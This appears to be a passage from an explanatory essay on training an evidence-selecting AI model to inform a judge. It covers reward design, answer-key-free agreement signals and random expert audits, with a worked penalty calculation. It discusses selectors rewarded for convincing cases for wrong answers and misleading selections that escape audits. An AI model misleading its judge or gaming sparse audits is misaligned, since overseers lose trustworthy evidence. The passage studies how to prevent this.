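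A better reward for a selector would be the probability that a judge gives to the right answer after reading the selected evidence *E*. The selector would maximize *p*(right answer | *E*, question, options), whereas the 2019 agents maximized the probability of whichever answer they were assigned. The selector would then get no reward for making a convincing case for a wrong answer. Like the citation reward that Zhang and colleagues used, this reward needs an answer key.

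Without an answer key, a developer could have the judge answer from the full source, then reward the selector when its passages lead the judge to the same answer. This turns the comparison test into a training signal. For the fire report, it would reward selecting a few sentences about the wiring and penalize selecting three about the kitchen, even if no one knew what caused the fire.

The selector would then learn to reproduce the judge's mistakes, such as any misunderstanding of electrical evidence. The method also works only on sources that some judge can read in full, so a developer would have to train on those and hope that what the selector learns carries over to longer ones. The developer could check this by training the selector on short reports, then testing it on reports 10 times as long that experts have read carefully.

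Random audits could extend the signal to larger sources, but the penalty would have to be large. Suppose a misleading selection raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, approval is worth one point of reward, and experts read the full source behind 5% of answers. If they catch every misleading selection in those answers, the penalty must exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.05, or six points, before honest selection has the higher expected reward. If they catch only half, it must exceed 12 points. Large, rare penalties make training unstable, and they also punish honest selectors whenever an auditor wrongly flags their work.
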